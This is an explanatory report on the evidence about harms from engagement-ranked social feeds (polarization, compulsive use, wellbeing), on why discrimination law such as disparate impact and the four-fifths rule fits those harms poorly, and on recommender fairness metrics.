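Taken together, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, roughly the amount it has grown every two and a half years over the long run. Two of the five alternatives had a statistically significant effect on their own: adding news (0.044 SD) and promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones (0.042 SD). The trial found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

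Companies might object that such feeds would reduce engagement, and in the trial active use did fall by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but it rose by 19 seconds on X. A platform that wanted only to maximize time would presumably have made a change that added 19 seconds already, so X's normal ranking may have been giving up some social good for no commercial gain. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), mainly in the groups that received extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization without significantly worsening people's reported experience.

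The trial covered only desktop browsers, while most people scroll on their phones. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, a little over half met the conditions for the analysis, and the last survey received only 3,739 responses. The polarization result is small enough that another team should try to replicate it. However, it is similar in size to Piccardi and colleagues' result, even though this trial used different methods and ran much longer.

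Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because users would then have a reason to write less divisive posts. Experiments that change the feeds of a few thousand scattered users cannot test this, and the same limitation applies to the findings of no effect.

### Like-minded sources, falsehoods and YouTube's "rabbit holes"

Reducing the amount of politically like-minded content in some users' Facebook feeds during the 2020 election did not measurably reduce polarization, although some popular accounts blame such content more than ranking in general. *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, a summary by Stanford's business school, reports that about half of what American adults saw on Facebook that year came from like-minded sources and less than 15 percent came from opposing ones. Feeling warmer towards opponents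 may depend more on seeing less abuse of them than on hearing their arguments.

In the latest results from the 2020 collaboration with Meta, published in July 2026, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested another explanation, that sources spreading falsehoods are to blame. They removed such sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers for three months. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies online misinformation, describes the experiment in *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary republished by the University of Technology Sydney. Exposure to the targeted sources fell by about 70 percent, but none of the ten outcomes measured, including polarization and belief in false claims, changed detectably on either platform.

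The change to people's feeds removed only about 3 of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, while Meta's emergency measures were already in force. The researchers also counted a source as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checkers had caught it twice. Rizoiu therefore reads the result as a finding about known repeat offenders, which provides little evidence about falsehoods nobody flagged.

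A third account, common among commentators in the late 2010s, is that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step towards extremist videos. The studies that Milli and colleagues review found that people often reached extreme channels through links on other sites or through their own subscriptions. One of them, by Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), found that viewers of these channels tended to already hold strong racial or gender resentment. This suggests that demand explains much of the viewing. But Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020, after YouTube had announced in 2019 that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, so their findings do not show that the earlier fears were wrong.

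In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube, filled it with real videos and gave nearly 9,000 participants either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slant influenced what people watched but had little effect on their policy views. However, the exposure was brief and took place on an experimental site, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of years of ordinary viewing.

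### Compulsive use

The best-known estimate of compulsive use comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They paid some participants to use these apps less for three weeks. Use fell by 39 percent and stayed below the control group's level after the payments stopped, which indicates that the apps are habit-forming, meaning that using them today makes people want to use them more tomorrow.

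Habitual use is not necessarily a problem. To find out whether people wanted to use the apps less, Allcott and colleagues gave some participants a tool for limiting their own screen time from the next day onward. People who expect to use the apps only as much as they think best would have no need for such a tool. Participants who received it cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, without being paid to do so.

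Allcott and colleagues then fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people would use social media 31 percent less if they had no self-control problems. This is higher than the 16 percent because the model also accounts for habits and for temptations that people fail to foresee. The three economists still put the figure at about a third in *Digital addiction*, a 2026 Brookings policy brief.

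The estimate supports the story of the woman who watches until half past twelve, and it is based on people's choices as well as their complaints. Because it comes from a model, it depends on assumptions about what people would do under conditions that nobody observed. It is also an average over people who agreed to install tracking software during the pandemic. It covers use of the apps as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the problem is due to ranking.

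Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues both found that ranking increases use, at least when people switched feeds in one direction. But some of the extra use may be welcome. To show that ranking makes use compulsive, a trial would have to test whether people exceed their intended use by more on ranked feeds than on chronological ones, or whether they set themselves stricter limits on ranked feeds. The feed experiments described above measured engagement but made neither comparison. The engagement objective could plausibly cause compulsive use, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts, but direct evidence is missing.

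People may also keep using an app they dislike because everyone else uses it. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel, Jiménez-Durán and Roth, 2023) examined this in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. On average, TikTok users wanted $59 to leave the app for four weeks while other students stayed. But they would have paid $28 for all the students, including themselves, to leave together. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

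Each student may have been making a sensible choice given what the others did, not necessarily failing at self-control, because being the only one without TikTok is worse than having it. Other groups may feel differently from college students, and a better ranking would not by itself remove the fear of missing out. The finding still weakens the argument that people who keep coming back to an app must be better off. It also shows a limitation of experiments in which individuals quit alone, since these measure the effect of leaving an app while everyone else still has it.

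### Wellbeing

For many years, most evidence on wellbeing came from surveys that asked people how much they used social media and how they felt. The best-known analysis, by Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019), covered more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their wellbeing, a correlation of about 0.06. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and others replied that the analysis combined social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys, and that the link between social media and girls' wellbeing is stronger.

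A correlation of any size does not show what causes what. Unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones, or a lonely summer may increase both scrolling and sadness. Allcott and Gentzkow later checked how misleading correlations can be by analysing the same people with survey methods and with a randomized experiment. The survey methods gave wrong answers, and the errors were not consistently in one direction.

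In a 2018 American trial run by Allcott and Gentzkow, leaving Facebook improved subjective wellbeing by about 0.09 SD. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports their next experiment, which was more than ten times larger. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election, and offered 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off it for one. After the election, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

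Leaving Facebook improved an index of these feelings by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result is not statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested. Allcott and colleagues compare these effects with those of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy, which average 0.27 SD. The Facebook effect is about a fifth of that.

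People who left Facebook gained 37 minutes a day but spent about three-quarters of that time on other apps, and those who left Instagram gained 20 minutes and spent all of it on other apps. Many of these apps also rank by engagement. The experiment therefore measured the effect of replacing one feed with a mix of others, and it could miss a harm that they all share.

An effect of leaving a platform also doesn't show that ranking caused the harm. A study cited by Allcott and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health. Facebook had no news feed then, but students could compare themselves with everyone else on campus.

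Experiments that changed how feeds are ranked have found no lasting effect on wellbeing. In Gauthier and colleagues' trial on X, switching the ranking on or off made no detectable difference to life satisfaction. The alternative feeds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, none of which was designed mainly to improve mood, had no detectable effect on wellbeing over several months when taken together. When Piccardi and colleagues hid hostile posts, people rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but by the end of the week the two groups' general accounts of their emotions did not differ significantly.

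### What small averages can hide

The table sets out how far the evidence supports each link.

| Harm | Caused by the platform? | Caused by ranking? | Caused by the engagement objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarization | Mixed: a small effect in 2018, almost none in 2020 | Switching feeds had no detectable effect on hostility between parties, though X's ranking moved some opinions to the right | Partly supported: engagement ranking on Twitter favoured hostile posts, and reordering feeds reduced hostility by one or two points in 100 |
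| Compulsive use | Well supported: self-control problems explain perhaps a third of use | Ranking increases use, but nobody has shown how much of the increase is unwanted | Predicted by theory, without a direct test |
| Lower wellbeing | Supported for adults, with small effects | No lasting effect found | Engagement-ranked tweets made readers angrier and sadder in the moment, but also happier |

A small average effect can be large in total when it applies to many people. Leaving Facebook raised happiness by an average of 0.053 points on a five-step scale from "never" to "all of the time". If 100 million users left and had the same average response, the total gain would be equivalent to 5.3 million people moving up one step, for example from "sometimes" to "often".

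The same average could also result from severe harm to a minority. An average improvement of 0.06 SD could mean that everyone gained 0.06 SD, or that 6 percent of people gained a full standard deviation, which is a large effect, while the rest gained nothing. It could also mean that 15 percent gained that much and everyone else became slightly worse off. Researchers comparing group averages cannot distinguish between these cases unless they know which people to look at.

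Allcott and colleagues found that women aged 18 to 24 gained 0.111 SD from leaving Instagram, more than twice the gain in any of the other three age and sex groups. This fits widespread worries about young women, but the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between the four groups fell just short of statistical significance. The effects were not reliably larger for heavy users or for people who felt worse at the start. So if severe harm is concentrated in a few people, neither time spent nor low mood reliably identifies them.

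Exposure to untrustworthy sources is concentrated too. About 23 percent of American Facebook accounts accounted for nearly 80 percent of it, and these sources supplied most of the political and social content that the most exposed 2.5 percent saw from pages and groups. Removing the sources had no measurable effect even on the heaviest consumers, but UTS notes that the estimates for this group are less precise.

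The people at greatest risk may also be missing from the experiments. Participants in the 2020 deactivation trials had to agree to give up their accounts for $25 a week, and people who struggle to stop using an app are less likely to accept that offer. Fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed the study. All the participants were adults, as were those in the feed experiments on X and in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. These trials therefore neither confirm nor rule out the severe harms to individual teenagers that juries have since considered.

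## Why discrimination law needs a protected group and a comparison

Discrimination law gives a remedy to people who fare worse than others because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. US authorities have used it against one system that runs on predicted engagement, which decides which Facebook users see housing adverts. It offers much less to a user whose feed keeps her up at night. The explanation is inferred from the elements of a discrimination claim, not taken from a court's holding in a particular case.

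### The elements of a claim

In both the United States and the European Union, a discrimination claim requires a protected characteristic, an area of life that the law covers, worse treatment or a worse effect, and someone to compare the claimant with.

Several American statutes list protected characteristics. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, lists race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Fair Housing Act adds disability and having children in the household, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act adds marital status, age and income from public assistance. The EU's equality directives also have closed lists. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (Wachter, 2022) describes how firmly the European Court of Justice has kept to them. The court held that chronic sickness is not a protected ground and that obesity counts only where it amounts to a disability.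 It protected a woman whose employer mistreated her because of her child's disability, but stressed that the list of grounds was exhaustive.

The covered fields are narrow too. Outside jobs, housing and credit, the main US federal statute on private businesses covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres, and it omits sex. EU law forbids race and sex discrimination in access to goods and services generally, but the 2004 directive on sex exempts the content of media and advertising. The directives on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation cover only work. A feed of free videos is therefore at the edge of these laws or outside them, whoever it harms. Some US state laws reach further. In 2023, a California appeals court let a woman sue Facebook over insurance adverts she said it had kept from her because of her age and sex.

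Discrimination law also requires a comparison. EU law defines direct discrimination as treating a person less favourably than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation", so the other person may be hypothetical. American courts usually look for an actual person. In *Holman v. Indiana* (2000), a husband and wife complained that the same supervisor had sexually harassed them both. A federal appeals court rejected their sex discrimination claims because, by their own account, he had treated a man and a woman the same way. The ruling did not condone the harassment, but it meant that the couple needed another kind of law to challenge it.

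The requirement of a comparison has exceptions. The European Court of Justice held in 1990 that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is sex discrimination even if no man applied for the job. In such cases the claimant does not need a comparator, but she must still connect what happened to her with a protected characteristic.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination claim. In a disparate treatment claim, an employer or landlord treated someone worse because of a protected characteristic, for example by refusing to interview women. In a disparate impact claim, a neutral-looking practice burdens one protected group more than another without adequate justification, and the claimant does not have to prove intent.

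JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the second kind to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had openly confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. When it dropped that policy in 1965, it required workers who wanted to leave the department to have a high-school diploma or satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests. According to the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men. White employees without diplomas who had started before the requirement were doing the better-paid jobs well. The court ruled unanimously that the company had broken the law, whatever its intentions, because it had not shown that the diploma or the tests were related to the work.

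Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The worker first identifies a particular practice and shows that it causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve it equally well with less disparity.

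The EU equivalent is indirect discrimination, in which an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and lacks an objective justification. Wachter gives the example of poor conditions for part-time workers, which usually affect women more than men.

How large must a disparity be? In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted a rule of thumb in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate:

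impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. For the diploma requirement in *Griggs*, the ratio would have been 12/34, or 0.35. A smaller gap may also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and an employer with a ratio of 0.35 can still try to justify its practice.

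### A feed that harms every group equally

Suppose the rule applied to feeds. Three platforms each have a million female and a million male users, and each platform's feed seriously harms some of its users.

| Feed | Women harmed | Men harmed | People harmed | Ratio of harm rates (lower/higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 200,000 | 1.0 |
| B | 10% | 5% | 150,000 | 0.5 |
| C | 40% | 40% | 800,000 | 1.0 |

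Feed B might give women a discrimination claim, although it harms fewer people than feed A or feed C. Feeds A and C would not, and the ratio is the same for both. If the company behind feed A protected half the men it was harming, nobody would be worse off, but it would have created a disparity between men and women.

Feed B can pass the four-fifths rule, depending on how the rule is read. The rule compares the rates at which people obtain a benefit, such as a job. If the benefit is avoiding harm, the rate is 90 percent for women and 95 percent for men, which gives a ratio of 0.95, well above the 0.8 threshold. With 5 percent of men harmed, the feed would have to harm more than 24 percent of women to fail. A claimant would do better to rely on statistical significance. With only a thousand users in each group, the gap between 10 and 5 percent is more than four standard errors, and courts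 often treat two or three as enough.

A policy can satisfy a test of equality even if it harms everyone. Three months after *Griggs*, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Palmer v. Thompson* that Jackson, Mississippi, could close its public swimming pools after courts had ordered it to desegregate its facilities. The majority reasoned that Black and white residents had lost the pools alike. The case concerned the Constitution, not Title VII, and many lawyers have criticised the decision because of the city's apparent motive.

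Discrimination law compares groups of people under the same feed, such as women with men or Black users with white users. A diffuse harm would show up in a comparison between feeds, like those in the experiments on polarization and wellbeing, which compared people using an engagement-ranked feed with similar people using another feed or none. An alternative feed becomes relevant only at the last step of a disparate impact case, after the claimant has proved a disparity between groups.

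### The case that fitted: Facebook's adverts

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, and Facebook chooses which members of that audience see the advert by holding an auction for each available slot. The advert with the highest "total value" wins. This value combines the advertiser's bid with estimates of how likely people are to act on the advert and how relevant it is to the user. Apart from the bid, the calculation resembles the weighted sum that ranks an ordinary feed.

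Critics first objected to the audiences that advertisers chose. In 2016, reporters from ProPublica, a news organisation, bought housing adverts on Facebook that excluded users by "ethnic affinity". Facebook later settled lawsuits by agreeing to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, gender or ZIP code. In March 2019, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with breaking the Fair Housing Act. The department also alleged that even if an advertiser wanted a broad audience, Facebook itself would show the advert mainly to the kinds of people it expected to engage. Facebook replied that the department had no evidence of this.

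Within days, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) published evidence in *Discrimination through optimization*. They spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts. They ran the adverts being compared at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that all faced the same competition from other advertisers. Facebook reports viewers' gender but not their race, so the researchers took names from North Carolina's voter records, which list race. They drew white voters from one set of areas and Black voters from another, and inferred viewers' race from Facebook's figures on where they lived. They also ran each housing advert with the areas swapped, in case people in different places wanted different homes.

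The adverts for eleven kinds of job reached very different audiences. Lumberjack adverts reached an audience that was over 90 percent male and over 70 percent white, while janitor adverts reached one that was over 65 percent female and over 75 percent Black. Adverts for supermarket cashiers reached an audience as much as 85 percent female. Among the housing adverts, the audience was an estimated 49 percent white for one offering cheap houses to buy and 27 percent white for one offering luxury rentals.

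Facebook's predictions were part of the cause. Ali and colleagues made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98 percent transparent, so users saw only a white square. The masculine pictures still reached a higher proportion of men than the feminine ones, and the proportions were much the same as for the visible originals. Users could not have been responding to pictures they could not see, so software must have classified the adverts and steered them. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures on adverts for bodybuilding and cosmetics after six and a half hours. Within an hour, the proportions of men and women reached had reversed, but neither group's click rate had changed significantly.

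Budget also affected who saw an advert. The same advert's audience was over 55 percent male on a very small daily budget and under 45 percent male on a large one, probably because advertisers compete harder for women's attention and low bidders lose those auctions. Predicted engagement therefore explains only some of the unequal delivery. A few dozen job and housing adverts also cannot show how Facebook delivered such adverts in general. Ali and colleagues do not call every skew discrimination. They think the skew in the cosmetics advert is unlikely to have legal consequences, but treat the skew in the job and housing adverts as potentially illegal.

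After taking over the housing case, the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, in June 2022 and settled the same day. It alleged that Meta's algorithms relied on protected characteristics (disparate treatment) and affected groups differently (disparate impact). Without admitting wrongdoing, Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and gave up a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers.

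Meta also built what it called a Variance Reduction System. Once enough people have seen a housing advert, the system compares them, by sex and estimated race, with the advertiser's chosen audience. If women make up half the audience but only 35 percent of the viewers, the system adjusts the advert's bidding so that more of the next viewers are women. It works with totals for each group, and estimates race partly from surnames and places of residence. The settlement required Meta to bring the difference to 10 percent or less by the end of 2023 for 91.7 percent of covered adverts by sex and for 81 percent by estimated race. Meta agreed to court supervision until June 2026 and said it would extend the system to job and credit adverts.

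Why did the law reach this use of predicted engagement?

| Element | Housing advert on Facebook | Video feed that keeps people up |
|---|---|---|
| Protected characteristic | Race or sex | None, if it affects every group alike |
| Covered field | Housing | Entertainment, mostly outside US federal law |
| Worse effect | A lower chance of seeing the advert | Lost sleep |
| Comparison | Other people in the advertiser's chosen audience | The same user with a different feed |

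The last row also shows why the remedy suited the case. An advertiser can afford to show an advert to only so many people, so a complaint about its delivery is mostly about who those people are. The Variance Reduction System can correct who sees the advert without changing how many people do. A platform could reduce lost sleep for everybody, because one user's sleep doesn't come at another's expense. If Meta applied the same method to compulsive use, it would equalise overuse between men and women but could leave the total unchanged.

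### Disparate impact after 2025 and 2026

A case like the one against Meta would be harder for the federal government to justify now under its own policies. In April 2025, President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) advised the EEOC that the agency's interpretation of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, was unconstitutional. According to the law firm Clark Hill's summary, *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026), the office objected that the guidelines allow liability for unequal outcomes alone, which might lead employers to take race into account to avoid being sued. The opinion would also require workers to prove that a practice is unreasonable.

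Several agencies have acted on the same policy. The Transportation Department said in June that it was rescinding part of its civil rights rules, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). In July, the Education Department stopped treating school policies that disproportionately harm one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, gave up disparate impact cases in August, arguing that they exceed its powers, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC rescinded two guidance documents on June 30 and has since sent the White House a proposal, for review, to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines,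 according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Disparate impact law has nevertheless survived. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, another law firm's note, points out that the June opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change to the statute. Workers can still bring their own claims under Title VII, and state laws remain in place, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, and an agency cannot overrule that decision.

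The legal argument is also unsettled. In a reply to the opinion published in November, the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that it misdescribes how claimants prove disparate impact and misreads the statute (abstract quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). *Griggs* illustrates their first point. Duke Power lost because it could not justify its requirements, not merely because fewer Black workers met them.

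For recommenders, the changes matter most in cases like the one against Meta. Unequal delivery can result from predicting clicks, without anyone intending to exclude people, so a claimant limited to a disparate treatment claim may struggle to prove intent. The changes have little effect on the users of feed A, who already had no disparate impact claim.

### "Sad teens" and other groups made by algorithms

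Another response is to recognise more groups. Wachter, a legal scholar at Oxford, observes that software now sorts people into categories such as dog owners, video gamers and "sad teens". Facebook was reported in 2017 to have told advertisers it could detect when teenagers felt insecure, though it denied letting advertisers target people by their emotional state. Other groups have no name, because an algorithm defines them by patterns in clicks, mouse movements or pixels.

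If such a group overlaps heavily with a protected one, its members may be able to bring an indirect discrimination claim. If it does not, Wachter concludes that current law will rarely help them. Dog owners, for example, do not share an inborn trait or a choice as fundamental as religion. They have no history of oppression, and a lender who charges them more is probably not expressing contempt for them. Groups defined by mouse movements may last only a few minutes, and their members don't know they belong to them. There may also be no suitable comparator, because it is hard to identify another group that does better.

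Yet the members of these groups can lose the same things as victims of ordinary discrimination, such as a job or a loan. Wachter cites Dutch insurers that charged more for flats with certain combinations of numbers and letters in their addresses, and lenders that judged borrowers by how fast they scrolled through a website. Her theory of artificial immutability says that the law should treat such criteria like traits a person cannot change, because in practice she cannot control them. She gives five reasons why a person may lack control:

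- Opacity: she does not know which group she is in or how it affects the decision.
- Vagueness: she is told something, for instance that her online behaviour matters, but too little to act on.
- Instability: the system changes its criteria as it learns.
- Involuntariness and invisibility: it uses signals such as eye movements, which she cannot easily control or may not know it collects.
- Lack of social concept: the group corresponds to nothing that people have a word for.

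Transparency does not solve all of these problems. Telling a job applicant that software tracks her eye movements does not enable her to move them the way the employer prefers. Wachter therefore wants decision-makers to show in advance that their data are acceptable and relevant to the decision, and that their methods are reliable. She leaves open when using an artificially immutable trait would be justified.

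The theory concerns decisions about access to things like work, credit and education, but it might be extended to the woman who watches videos until half past twelve. The extension works best if the ranking exploits a weakness that only some users have. Suppose the system infers from tiny pauses in her scrolling that she belongs to a cluster of people who cannot stop watching after midnight, and shows that cluster more gripping videos. She does not know that the cluster exists, has no name for it, and cannot easily control her pauses. All five conditions might hold, and a court that accepted the theory could recognise the cluster as a protected group. It could then compare her with users who were not shown the more gripping videos.

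If the platform serves gripping videos to everyone, or starts the next video automatically for everyone, it has not singled out any group, so there is no trait that could count as immutable under the theory. More control over the criteria might not help either. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user may understand that watching one video brings another and still watch for too long, because her impulsive self keeps choosing to watch.

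A more radical change would be to drop the comparison. Wachter discusses the philosopher Sophia Moreau, who argues that discrimination law protects freedoms each person is owed regardless of what other people have. Other scholars dispute this. Even Moreau's account still requires a trait, because the wrong is making someone bear the burden of other people's assumptions about it. A court could also drop the trait and protect everyone's control over their own time, which would cover the late-night viewer. But the court would then be enforcing a general right to autonomy, and little that is distinctive of discrimination law would remain.

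### If girls and minors are harmed more

The example of feed A assumes equal harm, but real feeds may well harm some groups more than others. The wellbeing research described earlier gives some reason to suspect that girls and young women fare worst, though it does not settle the question. If they do fare worst, the problem may seem to fit discrimination law after all.

Sex is a protected characteristic, so girls would meet the first requirement. The law must also cover the activity, and a social feed is not a job, a home or a loan. As described above, the federal statute on private businesses omits sex, and the EU directive on sex discrimination in services exempts media content. A platform might argue that its feed is media content, and a claimant might answer that the ranking is a service separate from the posts. Claimants could also turn to broader state laws, but California's main statute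 of this kind generally requires intentional discrimination, and a platform that applies the same ranking formula to girls and boys can deny that it intended any difference.

Age is a less promising protected characteristic. The US federal law on age discrimination at work protects only people aged 40 and over, and the rule for credit excludes anyone too young to sign a contract. EU directives prohibit age discrimination only at work. Lawmakers more often treat childhood as a reason for different treatment, and Wachter mentions child labour laws as an age distinction that nobody wants to abolish. Parents who want protection for minors are usually asking for special rules for children rather than equal treatment with adults.

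Teenage girls are also defined by both age and sex, so a comparison by sex alone can miss harm to them. Suppose a feed harms 15 percent of teenage girls and 5 percent of everyone else, and teenage girls are a tenth of its female users. It then harms 6 percent of all female users and 5 percent of male users. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.83, above the four-fifths threshold, even though teenage girls face three times the risk that everyone else does.

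In *Parris*, a case Wachter discusses, the European Court of Justice refused to recognise a combined ground of this kind. A pension scheme covered a member's surviving partner only if the couple had formalised their relationship before the member turned 60. Mr Parris could not meet that condition because the law had not allowed him a civil partnership in time. The court held that if there was no discrimination by age alone or by sexual orientation alone, combining the two did not create any. Some American courts have been more willing to combine sex with age in employment cases, but those cases involved older women, whom both federal statutes already protect.

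Even a successful claim would address only part of the harm. Feed B harms 100,000 women and 50,000 men. If it harmed women at the same rate as men, it would still harm 100,000 people, so the disparity accounts for a third of the harm. The men have no claim, and a court order to close the gap need not help them. The women might also receive little. Under Title VII, a worker who proves disparate impact but not intentional discrimination can get the practice changed and may recover lost pay, but cannot get compensation for pain or distress.

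A discrimination claim could still be useful where the disparity is part of the wrong, for instance if a platform knew that its ranking led girls towards dieting videos and fixed the problem only for boys. But a parent whose daughter has developed an eating disorder does not usually object that boys are doing better. She would have the same grievance if the feed had harmed her son, and she can bring it more directly as a negligence claim, which does not require her to show that another group fared better.

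## What fairness research measures in recommenders and what it leaves out

Unlike courts, fairness researchers can study an entertainment feed even if no statute covers it, and they can choose which groups to compare and what to compare them on. Yet most of their measures for recommenders still compare groups, usually on exposure or accuracy.

### Allocative and representational harm

In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach divided the harms of machine learning into two types. According to *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), they define an allocative harm as one that occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources from certain people or groups. For example, hiring software might rank men's CVs above women's. A representational harm lies in how a system portrays a group. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani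 and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returns pictures of Black women.

Crawford presented the distinction the same year in a conference keynote, which Gizmodo reported. She described allocative harms as immediate, discrete and easy to quantify, and representational harms as long-term, diffuse and hard to formalize. Most researchers have worked on allocative harms. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) says work on allocation has a "toolbox" for diagnosing and reducing harm, and calls research on representation "a relative backwater".

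A compulsive feed doesn't fit well as either an allocative or a representational harm. A woman who watches videos until half past twelve loses sleep, which is a resource, but the system doesn't give that sleep to anyone else or take more from her group than from others. Crawford's description of representational harms as diffuse and hard to formalize fits better, but the feed would keep her up just as late if it never portrayed a social group.

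Researchers later added quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works worse for some groups. One study that Shelby and colleagues cite found that speech recognition systems got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. A feed that keeps users in every group equally engaged has no such gap in performance.

### Equal exposure for providers

Much fairness research on recommenders concerns the people who supply the items, such as musicians, sellers or job applicants. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, treat users' attention as a scarce resource that a ranking distributes among them. An item's exposure is

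exposure of item *i* = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the system puts item *i* in position *j*, and vⱼ is the attention that position *j* receives. A common assumption is vⱼ = 1/log₂(1 + *j*), which gives 1 for the first position, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third.

Suppose six people apply for a programming job. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranking them by relevance gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, or 45 percent less, although their average relevance differs by only 0.03. (Singh and Joachims put the gap at 30 percent, which is closer to the difference between the two averages.)

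They offer three rules for correcting this:

- Equal exposure: both groups have the same average exposure.
- Exposure in proportion to relevance: average exposure divided by average relevance is the same for both groups.
- Clicks in proportion to relevance: the expected click rate divided by average relevance is the same for both groups.

They call the second and third rules "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" constraints, although neither matches the legal claim of that name. Their algorithm finds the mixture of rankings most useful to the user among those that satisfy the chosen rule. In a version of the hiring example, equal exposure reduces the ranking's usefulness to the employer by only 0.4 percent. The reduction would be much larger if one group were mostly irrelevant to the job.

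*Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* examines eight families of exposure measures for individual items and finds that some always give a near-perfect score, even when exposure is very unequal.

### Fairness to several sides of a market

Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, distinguishes the consumers who receive recommendations, the providers who supply the items, and the platform that matches them. Some systems need to be fair to consumers, for example by showing jobs with similar salaries to women and men with similar qualifications. Others need to be fair to providers. Burke's example is Kiva, a charity site whose members fund small loans and might neglect some of the partners who request them. A rental site may need to be fair to both minority tenants and minority landlords.

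Burke mostly describes these goals in words, but he gives a formula for one way of being fair to providers. Providers bid for places in the recommendations with an artificial currency. If the total budget is *B*, each of the *p* providers in the protected group gets *B*/(2*p*) and each of the *q* others gets *B*/(2*q*). With a budget of 1,800, ten protected providers would get 90 each and ninety others would get 10 each, so each group could bid a total of 900.

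He adds that the system should ultimately maximize its owner's utility. The owner has reason to care about users because dissatisfied users may leave, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model this incentive gives users little protection from a compulsive feed.

### Equal recommendation quality for users

The usual measure of fairness to users compares how well the system serves two groups, Z₁ and Z₂. *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021) calls a system ε-fair if

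| average *M* in Z₁ − average *M* in Z₂ | ≤ ε

*M* is a score for recommendation quality that is usually higher when the items a user went on to choose were ranked near the top. A smaller ε means a fairer system, though achieving it may make recommendations much worse for the better-served group.

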